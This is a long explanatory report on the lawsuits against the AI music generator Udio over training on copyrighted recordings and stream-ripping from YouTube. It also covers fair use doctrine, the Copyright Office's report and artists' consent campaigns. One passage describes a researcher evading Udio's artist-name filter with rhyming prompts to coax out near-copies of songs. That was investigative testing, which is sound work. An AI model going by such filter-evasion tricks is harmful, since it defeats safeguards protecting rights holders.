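# Udio in the debate over AI training data, consent and copyright

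## The lawsuit against Udio and what Udio has admitted

Udio is an AI music generator. A user types a description (a genre, a mood, a theme, some lyrics) and within seconds the service returns two audio files, with or without singing. Former researchers from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind founded the company behind it, Uncharted Labs, in December 2023 and launched the service publicly on 10 April 2024. At first anyone could make 600 files a month for free. In May 2024 the company added subscriptions at $10 and $30 a month. Paying users can also upload a recording as a prompt.

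On 24 June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Udio's developer, Uncharted Labs, in the federal court for the Southern District of New York (case 1:24-cv-04777). They accuse it of copying their recordings without permission to train its models, and they brought a parallel case in Massachusetts against Suno, a rival music generator. Universal and Warner have since settled with Udio, but Sony is still suing, now in two cases. The court has ruled only on preliminary points and has not decided whether Udio's training was lawful, so most of what is known about the training comes from the parties' own filings. Udio has admitted some of the facts, and Sony alleges much more.

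### What training copies, and what the law protects

A generative model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model's output reflects the patterns in a large set of examples. Sony Music's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its second suit, describes how Sony says Udio carries out this process. Udio first downloads many recordings and their metadata. It then removes unwanted material and converts the rest to standard formats. Next, it makes further copies, encoded in a form the model can process, and trains the model. Sony believes Udio uses the copied files again in the technical refinement that follows. By this account, Udio has copied each recording at least twice before any user enters a prompt.

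Udio does not dispute the basic outline. In *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024), its lawyers describe a program that was "shown" many recordings and derived statistical insights from them, such as how drum beats differ between country and hip-hop or what shape a pop song tends to have. They insist that the finished model stores no copies, while Sony alleges that it has memorised Sony's recordings. The labels' case doesn't depend on this dispute, because they are suing over the copies Udio made while developing the model.

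The labels are suing over those copies and told the court that they were not alleging that Udio's outputs infringe their recordings, because the copyright in a sound recording is unusually narrow. US law puts two copyrights in a recorded song. One covers the melody and words and usually belongs to a music publisher. The other covers a particular recorded performance and usually belongs to a record company. Congress limited this second copyright in section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, which lets anyone record new sounds that imitate an existing recording, provided they don't reuse the recorded sounds. Udio's lawyers point out that this is how Taylor Swift could re-record her old albums while somebody else owned the originals.

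Udio's main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Courts judge it case by case, on four factors that Congress wrote into section 107:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work, with creative works nearer the core of copyright than factual ones;
3. how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was;
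4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Copying is "transformative" if its purpose or character differs from the original's. The greater the difference, the more it helps the copier on the first fair use factor. Udio argues that its copying is a textbook fair use because it takes place inside a technical process that the public never hears and serves to produce new, non-infringing music. Sony argues that all four factors weigh against Udio.

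### Working backwards from the output

When the labels sued, they could not see Udio's training data. On 25 April 2024, two weeks after the launch, they had written to the company asking it to stop using their recordings and to list everything it had trained on. According to Sony Music, Udio gave them no information about the source or contents of the data. So they tried different prompts until the service produced files with melodies and voices close to those of famous recordings. 404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued* includes a video that shows some of the results beside the prompts.

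In one of these tests, the labels' lawyers entered the lyrics of Frank Sinatra's "My Way" with the prompt "jazz frank Jacques sinatra Revaux my way ballad 1969" and reported melodic similarities to Sinatra's version throughout. They took this as proof that Sinatra's recording was in the training data.

A similar melody doesn't prove that Udio trained on a particular recording, as Udio explained in its answer of 1 August 2024. Spotify carries hundreds of recordings of "My Way", and a model could have learned the tune from any of them. The tune also belongs to the composition, which two publishers outside the lawsuit own. A similar voice is harder to explain by other people's cover versions, though the singer's other recordings might account for it. The tests made it likely that Udio had trained on commercial recordings, but could not reliably show which ones.

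Udio won that point but conceded a larger one. Its lawyers wrote that the recordings it trained on "presumably included recordings whose rights are owned by the Plaintiffs in this ...". They added that the case was no "whodunnit" and that the labels would be able to comb through the data in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. The concession was qualified, and the lawyers named no recordings and gave no number. But from August 2024 the argument was less about whether Udio had used the labels' music than about how much it had used, how it had obtained the music, and whether the law allows it.

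### The lock on YouTube

For more than a year the suit concerned only copying. On 6 October 2025, the plaintiffs amended it to also challenge how Udio obtained the files. Sony Music's *Sony v Udio amended complaint* (2025) alleges that Udio took them from YouTube by stream ripping, which means making permanent copies of audio that a service offers only for streaming. Universal dismissed its claims on 5 November and Warner on 25 November, each after agreeing to license music to Udio.

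The new claim rests on section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The section distinguishes between two kinds of digital lock. Access controls keep people from getting at a work, while copy controls let them in but stop them making copies. The law bans supplying tools to defeat either kind, but it bans the act of getting round a lock only for access controls. Sony accuses Udio of using a ripping tool, not of supplying one, so this claim succeeds only if YouTube's lock is an access control.

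According to Sony Music, every YouTube video has two web addresses, one for the page, which the viewer sees, and one for the media file, which is hidden. Sony says YouTube scrambles the file's address with the "rolling cipher", an algorithm it changes from time to time, to stop outside programs from fetching the file directly. Sony alleges that Udio got past the cipher with YT-DLP, a downloading tool.

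In its motion to dismiss the claim, Udio (2025) argued that the labels' own description was of a copy control. The argument has obvious intuitive appeal, since anybody with a browser can press play. Yout, a stream-ripping site, has made the same argument for years in a separate case against the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade body. According to Van der Sar (2025), the RIAA replies that Yout confuses the right to watch a stream with the right to download the file.

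The labels suing Udio relied on older cases about DVDs. Courts had held that breaking a disc's encryption violated the ban on circumventing access controls, even though the disc's buyer could lawfully watch the film on a licensed player. On this view, a single technical measure can control both access and copying. In *Record co response to Udio motion to dismiss* (2025), the labels also argue that a defendant's purpose in bypassing an access control is irrelevant. Udio responded to the DVD cases by arguing that YouTube's system works differently.

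Alvin Hellerstein, then the judge in the case, let the claim go ahead on 15 April 2026 without deciding which kind of lock the cipher is (Hellerstein 2026, *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). He wrote that the complaint did not explain the technology well enough for him to classify it, or to tell whether the difference from DVDs mattered. On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to accept the plaintiff's alleged facts as true and ask only whether they make a plausible claim, and he found that these did. Udio may raise the same argument again once there is evidence about how the cipher works.

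Other claimants have got equally far. Hellerstein applied the same reasoning in May in a suit by independent musicians, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026). *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping* (Boles, 2026) reports that another independent artist sued Udio in Iowa on 4 December. In the Massachusetts case, Suno objected that YouTube's measure inhibits copying and does not control access, but *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (Saylor, 2026) allowed the labels to add the claim. A New York judge also refused to dismiss a suit against the AI company Runway over scraped YouTube videos, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. The judges were deciding only whether the claims could proceed, so their rulings don't show a trend on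 the merits. Yout's case could carry more weight. Yout lost in a Connecticut district court in 2022 and appealed to the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal courts in New York. The appeal was still pending when Hellerstein wrote, and he told both sides they could bring him the result.

Fair use may not help Udio against the circumvention claim. Sony Music argues that fair use excuses copyright infringement, while circumvention is a separate violation with its own penalties. It cites a 2024 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that fair use has never guaranteed anyone access to a work by the copying technique they prefer. That court does not bind New York judges, but if its view prevails there, Udio could persuade a court that training is fair use and still have to pay for how it collected the training data. Udio also denies that the labels are persons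 "injured" by any circumvention, which the law requires of anyone who sues over it.

### What Udio admitted in April 2026

After losing its motion, Udio had to respond to the amended complaint paragraph by paragraph, and did so on 29 April. In *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint* (2026), Udio admits that it "obtained audio data from YouTube for use as training data", that it acquired "some of its training data" with YT-DLP, and that it built its models by showing the program a vast amount of different kinds of sound recordings. Admissions in an answer count as settled facts for that lawsuit, so Sony no longer has to prove them.

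Udio does not admit that it circumvented anything, which it treats as a legal conclusion. It pleads that it lacks the knowledge to say how YouTube designed its system, whether the recordings were under copyright, or whether Sony owns them. In US procedure, this counts as a denial. Udio denies outright that resemblances in its output show what it trained on. The "presumably included" sentence of 2024 does not reappear.

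Sony told the court in July that Udio had acknowledged building its models from "a vast number of sound recordings that it obtained from YouTube". That combines two admissions into a larger one. Udio has conceded that it used a vast number of recordings and that it took audio from YouTube, but it has not said what share of the recordings came from there. Sony itself alleges that "many (if not all)" of them did.

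### Fingerprints, and a second suit

By then Sony had much better evidence than prompting tests, because discovery had given its representatives access to the training data itself, in secured rooms at the office of Udio's outside lawyers. There was far too much audio to listen to, so the representatives used Audible Magic, a commercial system for recognising recordings.

Audible Magic's software reduces an audio file to a mathematical signature, called a fingerprint, and searches for it in a database built from recordings that copyright owners have supplied. Sony's side made fingerprints of the files in Udio's training data and sent them to Audible Magic for comparison. According to Sony Music, hundreds of thousands of files matched recordings that Sony companies own or control.

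The "My Way" objection fails because a fingerprint identifies a particular recording, not a tune. Udio would also have difficulty calling the method unreliable, since it hired Audible Magic itself in 2025 to fingerprint the tracks its users generate. The total is less certain, because it is Sony's own figure and no court has tested it. Sony refers in one place to hundreds of thousands of works and in another to hundreds of thousands of matching audio files. These numbers may differ, since a popular recording can be uploaded to YouTube many times. Even if many of the files were duplicates, a great deal of Sony's catalogue would still be in the data.

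Sony also alleges, based on the same material, that Udio has kept the recordings as a permanent library for training later models and developing products. Such a library would involve more copying than any one model needed. But the files' continued existence is weak evidence of one, because parties to a lawsuit must preserve relevant data, and Udio told the court in 2024 that it had preserved all of it.

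On 22 May 2026 Sony asked to add 30,442 recordings to its case. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings to Udio* reports that Hellerstein refused on 29 June and kept the case at the 333 works still in it. Document discovery was nearly over, and he thought that adding so many works would mean substantial further production, more disputes and in effect a different lawsuit. He wrote that Sony was entitled to seek damages for all its works but did not have to do so in that case.

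In response, Sony filed a second suit in the same court on 20 July (1:26-cv-6120) over 30,117 recordings, 325 fewer than it had tried to add to the first. It makes the same three claims: that Udio infringed recordings made since February 1972, that it infringed older recordings, which a separate statute covers, and that it circumvented YouTube's copy protection.

### What the statute allows in damages

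A copyright owner in the US can ask for statutory damages instead of proving an actual loss. The court then awards a sum for each infringed work, within limits set by Congress. The ceiling is $150,000 where the infringement was wilful, as Sony alleges. The ordinary minimum is $750. For an "innocent" infringer, one with no reason to believe it was infringing, a court may go down to $200, and Udio pleads in the first suit that any infringement was innocent. Multiplied out:

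| Amount per recording | First suit (333 recordings) | Second suit (30,117 recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 (wilful, maximum) | $49.95 million | $4.52 billion |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $249,750 | $22.6 million |
| $200 ("innocent" rate) | $66,600 | $6.0 million |

These figures are statutory limits, not forecasts. If Udio wins on fair use, the infringement damages are zero. If it loses, the maximum award is 750 times the minimum, and where the award falls would depend mostly on how a jury judges Udio's state of mind. The table shows why Sony filed a second suit, since the first would cost Udio at most about $50 million.

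Udio could also owe up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Nobody has established how many acts there were. If a court counted one for each recording in the second suit, the maximum would be about $75.3 million. On Sony's reading of the law, a fair use victory would not reduce that amount.

### The prompt logs

Music Business Worldwide expected both sides to seek summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) on fair use once document production closed on 25 August 2026. In December the two sides were still working out what evidence Udio would hand over. By then, Judge Jeannette A. Vargas had replaced Hellerstein in the first suit. Hellerstein died at the age of 92, according to AP's *Alvin K. Hellerstein, a federal judge who handled Trump, Maduro and 9/11* (2026). If Udio renews its argument in that suit about YouTube's lock, a different judge will consider it.

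The outstanding evidence is Udio's logs, which record what users typed and what the service produced. They could matter a good deal to the fourth fair use factor, because they bear on whether people use Udio in place of existing music. Sony quotes Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, as saying in May 2026 that more than 90 per cent of users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or song. Imitating a style does not infringe a sound recording, but logs full of such requests would help Sony argue that Udio's tracks compete with the recordings it trained on. Udio could more easily dispute this if the logs mostly showed people making birthday songs and private jokes.

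On 1 December 2026 Vargas ordered Udio to produce a sample of its prompt logs by 18 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). Udio and Sony had jointly asked for the extra time, and have hired a neutral statistician to help them draw a representative sample. Neither their letter nor the order gives the sample's size.

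## The Copyright Office's 2025 report and Udio's fair use defence

The U.S. Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) while Udio and the labels were still exchanging evidence. The report considers when a company may train a generative model on copyrighted works without permission. The Office had asked for comments in August 2023 and received more than 10,000. It concluded that some unlicensed training will be fair use and some will not. One of its examples of training with a weak claim to fair use describes almost exactly what Udio does.

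The Office released the report on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication version" and promised a final one soon, with no substantive changes expected. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Generative AI Training May Not Qualify for the Fair Use Defense* (2025) reports that President Trump had fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, who oversaw the Office, less than a day before the release. A day after it, he fired Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who ran the Office. By July the Office had still not issued a final version, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

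Even a final version of the report would not bind a court. The Register's statutory job is to conduct studies and advise Congress, and judges interpret fair use for themselves, following the Office only as far as its reasoning persuades them. The Office also wrote that it was not giving an opinion on specific cases. A footnote on market harm cites the labels' complaint against Suno for the allegation that some Suno tracks had drawn more than two million streams. The footnote does not cite the Udio complaint.

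### How transformative is a music generator?

The U.S. Copyright Office treats transformative use as a matter of degree, which depends on what the finished model does and how the developer deploys it. Its examples, from the most transformative to the least, are roughly these:

1. training a model for research, or for a closed system whose task can't replace the originals, such as content moderation;
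2. training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset, which will "often be transformative", because correcting grammar or translating emails is a long way from the purpose of a detective novel;
3. training on one type of work to produce more material for the same audience, which is "at best, modestly transformative";
4. training a model to produce near-copies, such as an image model that learns from a popular animated series and then draws its characters.

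The Office's example of training for the same audience is an audio model that learns from sound recordings in order to generate new ones. It writes that such a model "aims to occupy the same space in the market for music" and to satisfy the same desire for entertainment. The purpose would be more transformative if the developer instead used the model to remove unwanted distortion from recordings, even though the copying could be identical.

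Udio generates music, and Sony Music quotes David Ding, Udio's chief executive at the time, as wanting that music to be "indistinguishable from music that's created by professional human producers". The Copyright Office says a developer can strengthen its fair use case by effectively filtering what its model produces. But a filter that blocks near-copies of famous songs would still let Udio make new songs for the same audience.

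AI developers often reply that training is "non-expressive", meaning that the model extracts statistical facts about works but not the qualities that make them worth reading or hearing. Udio makes a version of this argument when it says that it derived "statistical insights" from recordings.

The U.S. Copyright Office considers the argument mistaken. Language models train on very long passages and so absorb how authors select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which is what expression in writing consists of. Developers of image models could have used footage from street cameras, but they choose attractive pictures because these lead to attractive output. The same reasoning applies to music. A company that only wanted its model to learn the sound of a snare drum could train it on drum samples instead of finished pop records.

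The Office also rejects the argument that training must be fair because it resembles human learning. A student could not claim fair use for copying every book in the library, and would have to buy or borrow them. People also keep only imperfect impressions of what they read and hear, whereas training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can create "at superhuman speed and scale". The library example counts somewhat less against Udio than against a company that used pirated books, because anybody may listen to songs on YouTube, but Udio also downloaded the files.

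### Copies obtained unlawfully

The U.S. Copyright Office says that knowingly training on pirated or illegally accessed works should count against fair use, but should not decide the question by itself. It reasons that copyright owners have a right to control access to their works, even when someone wants them for a fair purpose. It admits that the case law is unsettled, because the Supreme Court has doubted whether a copier's bad faith matters at all. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, had urged the Office not to make lawful access a fixed requirement.

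If judges adopt this view, the stream-ripping claim could both establish a separate violation and weaken Udio's fair use defence. That assumes the YouTube downloads were illegal access, a question about YouTube's lock that Hellerstein left open. The Office's example of training unlikely to be fair uses pirate sources to produce unrestricted output that competes in the market, when licences are reasonably available. Sony alleges all of this, but Udio has not admitted that its access was unlawful.

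### Udio's argument and the precedents

Besides pointing out that the public never hears its training copies, Udio's lawyers argued in the August 2024 answer that nobody owns a musical style, so a model that learns styles takes only what was already free to use. They also argued that because section 114(b) allows sound-alike recordings, a label has no right to prevent music that resembles its own.

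The U.S. Copyright Office gives less weight than Udio would like to whether the public hears the copies, because it focuses on the ultimate goal of the copying rather than the act itself. But public access does matter when the Office considers how much of each work the developer took. Copying whole works may be reasonable if the purpose is transformative, the model needs a large volume of data, and little or none of the copied material reaches the public. Udio has a decent argument on the amount taken, since the labels don't allege that its output infringes their recordings.

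Before the lawsuit, Udio told the labels that "an unbroken line of cases" was on its side. AI developers generally rely on three:

- **Google Books (2015).** Google scanned millions of books to build a search engine that showed readers only snippets. The Second Circuit, which binds Udio's judge, found this highly transformative. But Google's copies helped people find out what was in books, and Udio's help people make music.
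- **Sega v. Accolade (1992).** Accolade copied the code of Sega's games to learn what a game needed in order to run on Sega's console, then sold games of its own. No customer saw the copies, the new games competed with Sega's, and the court still ruled for Accolade. The Copyright Office's text assigns this case to the Second Circuit, but the Ninth Circuit decided it, so it does not bind a New York judge.
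- **Google v. Oracle (2021).** The Supreme Court let Google reuse Oracle's code so that programmers could apply their existing skills to a new mobile platform.

Sega is the strongest of these precedents for Udio. The Office distinguishes Sega and Oracle because the defendants in both cases copied functional code to remove a technical obstacle to new work. Musicians face no such obstacle, since they can make a country song without copying anyone's recording.

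Rightsholders rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol made a screenprint of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the print to a magazine. The Supreme Court held that this licensing served substantially the same purpose as the photograph, and that new meaning alone did not make it transformative. Sony Music similarly argues that Udio's files serve the same purpose as Sony's recordings and replace them. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, argues in an October brief in the litigation against OpenAI that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use decisions AI companies cite.

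*Warhol* isn't a perfect fit either, because Goldsmith's photograph was visible in Warhol's print, while the labels do not claim that Udio's tracks reuse their recorded sounds. The hard question is whether fair use covers copying that is complete but hidden, when the resulting product contains none of the original but competes with it. *Sega* comes closest to answering that question, but it was about software.

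### Market dilution

Under the fourth fair use factor, courts have usually looked for substitution, where people use the copy instead of the original. The U.S. Copyright Office argues for also counting market dilution, which is harm from a large volume of competing AI output, even if none of it copies the work in question. The Office calls this "uncharted territory".

The Office's argument starts from the statute, in which Congress wrote of "the effect" on the potential market without limiting the kind of effect. AI systems can produce so much work so quickly that they may crowd out the kind of work they were trained on. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, the Office expects readers to buy fewer human-written ones. It counts imitation of style as part of the harm, although copyright does not protect style by itself. For music, it adds Universal's point that streaming services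 pay royalties from a shared pool, so every AI track that attracts streams leaves less for musicians.

Critics object that copyright has never protected anyone from competition in general. Meta quoted *Sega* to the Office to argue that copying is not harmful merely because it lets the copier enter the market for the same type of work. Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, knew of no fair use case that had taken such a broad view of market harm. Udio also accuses the labels of using their copyrights to extend an unlawful monopoly over music. If Udio proved this "copyright misuse", the labels could not enforce those copyrights while the misuse lasted.

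Sound-alike recordings make the objection stronger in Udio's case than in a case about books. In *Google Books*, the court accepted that snippets might cost an author some sales, such as to a reader who needed only a single fact, but disregarded that loss because copyright doesn't protect facts. Udio can likewise argue that any money Sony may lose when listeners settle for sound-alikes shouldn't count, because section 114(b) puts imitation outside Sony's rights.

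There are two good replies to this. First, Congress protected only an "independent fixation of other sounds", and had in mind musicians playing the music again. Output from a model trained on the original recordings is arguably not independent of them. Second, and more importantly, Sony is suing over the copying Udio did in training. A tribute band can play without first copying a label's whole catalogue, and a right to imitate recordings need not include a right to copy them for training.

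### What the numbers show

Dilution is partly an empirical claim, and some figures can help test it. In May 2024 Music Business Worldwide reported that Udio was producing 10 music files a second. Udio admits only that the article made this claim. If the rate was right and held constant, Udio was producing 864,000 files a day, or about 315 million a year. But most of them probably never reached an audience, because each prompt yields two files, many of them 30-second clips, and users presumably discard a lot of attempts.

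The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, from all generators combined. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent.

The streaming share helps Udio's case. If a service divided a fixed pool strictly by streams, AI tracks would take 1–3% of the money, and genuine listeners would account for only part of that. AI tracks seem to be far more prominent among uploads than in what people listen to.

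Sony can reply that Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so Deezer's figures reflect a service that resists dilution. The 1–3% is also a share of all listening, including decades of old hits. AI tracks could have a larger share of listening to new releases, where unknown musicians compete. Fraud can also take money from a royalty pool. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a musician whom prosecutors charged with collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming AI-generated songs.

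None of these figures isolates Udio's contribution or the effect on any recording in the lawsuit. Sony's catalogue includes some of the world's best-known recordings, which are probably the least likely to suffer from large numbers of anonymous tracks. Dilution may most threaten musicians who aren't parties to Sony's case. Udio's prompt logs may therefore be better evidence than industry totals.

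### What courts have decided since

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025, and disagreed about dilution. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. He rejected the dilution argument, reasoning that teaching schoolchildren to write well also leads to more competing books and that copyright law isn't concerned with that.

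Judge Vince Chhabria took the opposite view in *Kadrey v. Meta* on 25 June, but Meta still won. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) records that he found training on thirteen authors' books highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but they had no evidence of it. Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was a bad one because no pupil can produce countless competing works. He expected market dilution to defeat many fair use defences once plaintiffs brought proper evidence.

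Both defendants won on training, which helps Udio somewhat. But both cases concerned general-purpose language models, which the Copyright Office considers more transformative than a music generator. Udio can't assume a court would treat a model that makes only music the same way. Alsup also treated the pirated library as a separate issue, which could help Sony, because it alleges that Udio kept its downloads as a permanent library.

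On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence, a start-up. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. A trial judge ruled against Ross in February 2025. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that he found that purpose and market effect favoured Thomson Reuters, that the other two fair use factors favoured Ross, and that the balance defeated fair use.

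The Third Circuit affirmed the ruling against Ross in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross had aspired to compete directly and used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Ross had also pointed the court to a Justice Department statement on AI, which Thomson Reuters said did not support fair use.

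Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, sums up how rightsholders read the decision in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. They have a point about Udio. Ross lost because its tool competed with the source and served a similar purpose, even though the tool did not generate text. Udio's tool makes the same type of work as its training data. The decision also means that the "unbroken line of cases" has at least one exception.

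The decision does not bind New York courts, and Udio can argue that its users create new expression, which fair use exists to encourage, while Ross's users only searched. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision's treatment of fair use and merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The merger dispute matters a good deal for one-sentence legal summaries but very little for pop records.

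The pending case closest in subject matter is *Concord v. Anthropic*, in California. In March 2026 music publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training its Claude models and in Claude's output, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April, arguing that the training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics in Claude's output, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

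Lee's remarks have encouraged each side in turn. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at a daylong hearing she seemed open to the idea that AI-made "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Remarks at hearings are weak evidence of how a judge will rule. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs against Anthropic and its chief executive, but allowed the publishers to amend them.

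A ruling against Anthropic on training would hurt Udio more than a ruling for Anthropic would help it. Claude does many things besides writing lyrics, so if training even a general-purpose model on songs is not fair use, Udio will have trouble defending a dedicated music generator. If Anthropic wins, Sony can argue that Udio's model lacks Claude's range of uses.

The New York federal district court hearing Udio's case may rule on fair use in another lawsuit first. OpenAI and its co-defendants have asked Judge Sidney Stein of that court for summary judgment, and the Copyright Alliance filed its brief opposing the motion. Stein's decision would not bind Vargas in Udio's case, but a Second Circuit ruling on appeal would bind her.

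## Artists' open letters and the question of consent

Musicians were objecting to AI music generators before Udio's public launch. On 1 April 2024, nine days before the launch, the Artist Rights Alliance, a US non-profit led by artists, published an open letter with more than 200 signatories. *Singers and stars try to pump the brakes on AI* (Berger, 2024) lists Billie Eilish, Nicki Minaj, Smokey Robinson and the estates of Bob Marley and Frank Sinatra among them.

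The signatories asked AI developers, technology companies and digital music services to pledge not to develop or deploy music-generation tools that "undermine or replace the human artistry of songwriters and artists" or deny them fair compensation. They thought AI had "enormous potential" if companies used it responsibly, and they did not ask anyone to give it up. In its press release, which Record of the Day ran as *200+ artists call on AI developers, tech platforms not to devalue music*, the Alliance singled out two practices as especially serious: training on music without permission to produce "copycats", and using AI "sound" to dilute royalties.

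The artists named no company. Complete Music Update's *200+ artists sign letter urging tech companies to stop using AI* (2024) suggests they had in mind platforms for user-generated content, which might offer their users AI music instead of paying for commercial tracks. Universal had pulled its catalogue from TikTok earlier that year, in a dispute partly about AI.

In its second complaint, Sony Music nevertheless quotes the letter against Udio's fair use defence, describing the copying as "directly aimed at replacing the work of human artists" and as a way of diluting royalty pools with AI-made sounds. The artists wrote those words about "some of the biggest and most powerful companies", at a time when Udio was a start-up that had not launched anything. The labels also quoted the letter in the first suit, and in response Udio admits only that the quoted words appear in the letter.

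The letter is poor evidence of market dilution. It contains no figures, it predates Udio's product, and US courts generally don't accept an out-of-court statement as proof that it is true. It does show that well-known musicians publicly objected to unlicensed training before Udio launched. That might help Sony argue that any infringement was wilful, if Sony could show that Udio's founders knew of the letter.

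### Ed Newton-Rex's tests

Eight days after the launch, Ed Newton-Rex published *Yes… Udio’s output resembles copyrighted music, too*. He had worked on generative AI at Stability AI and at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and now ran Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies whose training data is licensed. Udio would not say what it had trained on, so he looked for clues in its output.

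Udio tried to filter artists' names out of prompts, but Newton-Rex got around the filter with rhymes, such as "a Swedish band that rhymes with fabba". He also typed in slightly altered lyrics from ABBA's "Dancing Queen". In the resulting song, "we can jive" had the same basic melody as ABBA's "you can jive", with almost the same rhythm and backing harmony. A prompt about a band that rhymes with "the smeetles" produced two characteristic chord progressions from the Beatles' "Yesterday".

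He then let Udio generate the lyrics, and it produced words from "Yesterday", "Hotel California", Elton John's "Tiny Dancer" and Coldplay's "Yellow". In one case the filter replaced Coldplay's name, but the song still contained Coldplay's lyrics.

Matching rhythms are weak evidence where Newton-Rex supplied the lyrics, because the words largely dictate the rhythm. Matching pitches and chords are stronger evidence. The copied lyrics show that some model had learned them, but he did not know whether Udio wrote its lyrics with its own model or another company's, so they reveal little about the audio Udio trained on. He also didn't report how many attempts produced nothing recognisable.

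Newton-Rex allowed that his results could be explained by chance, training under licence, or training without one. The cover-version problem that Udio later raised about "My Way" also applies. His tests gave good reason to ask what was in the training data, but couldn't settle the matter. Sony's fingerprint matches are much better evidence. Udio pleads that its use was "validly licensed by express or implied license", but identifies no such licence in its answer.

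### From companies to governments

Newton-Rex later organised the Statement on AI Training, published on 22 October 2024. The one-sentence statement calls the unlicensed use of creative works for training a "major, unjust threat" to the livelihoods of the people behind them and says this use must not be permitted. Fortune (2024) reports thousands of signatories, including the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, Thom Yorke of Radiohead and ABBA's Björn Ulvaeus.

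The UK government was then considering a rule that would let AI companies train on any work unless its owner opted out. Newton-Rex said he had run opt-out schemes for AI companies and that most people miss even the best of them, according to The Art Newspaper (2024). In February 2025 he organised a protest album, *Is This What We Want?*, credited to more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, Annie Lennox and Damon Albarn. It consists of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. The twelve track titles spell out a demand that the British government not legalise "music theft" to benefit AI companies.

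The next large campaign, "Stealing Isn't Innovation", began in the US on 22 January 2026 with more than 700 supporters, according to Complex's *Common, Scarlett Johansson, and More Back Anti-AI ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign*. The supporters want AI companies to obtain licences, as some already do, instead of relying on fair use. The organiser was the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition started by the US record industry that also includes performers' groups. The Writers Guild of Ireland's *Human Artistry Campaign* (2026) describes plans for a full spread in the New York Times and says the campaign hoped to stop proposals in Congress to exempt AI training from copyright.

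None of these statements names Udio. The main change between 2024 and 2026 was the artists' audience. In April 2024 the Alliance's director, Jen Jacobsen, said "We're not thinking about legislation here", as Berger reports, and appealed to technology companies as partners. The later campaigns pressed lawmakers, which is probably a better use of a long list of famous names. A legislator can decide that musicians should have a veto because they want one, while a judge applying the fair use factors needs evidence about the particular copying and its effects.

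### Stop, ask first, or pay

The campaigns demand that companies stop making tools that replace musicians, ask before training on a work, and pay for using it. A company could meet one of these demands without meeting the others.

The 2024 letter asks for a mixture of the first and third. Its signatories complain that companies train without permission, but the pledge they wanted doesn't mention permission. Taken literally, the pledge would rule out even a fully licensed Udio if it replaced human artists. The Statement on AI Training and "Stealing Isn't Innovation" are mainly about getting permission first, so their supporters would have no complaint about the same fully licensed service.

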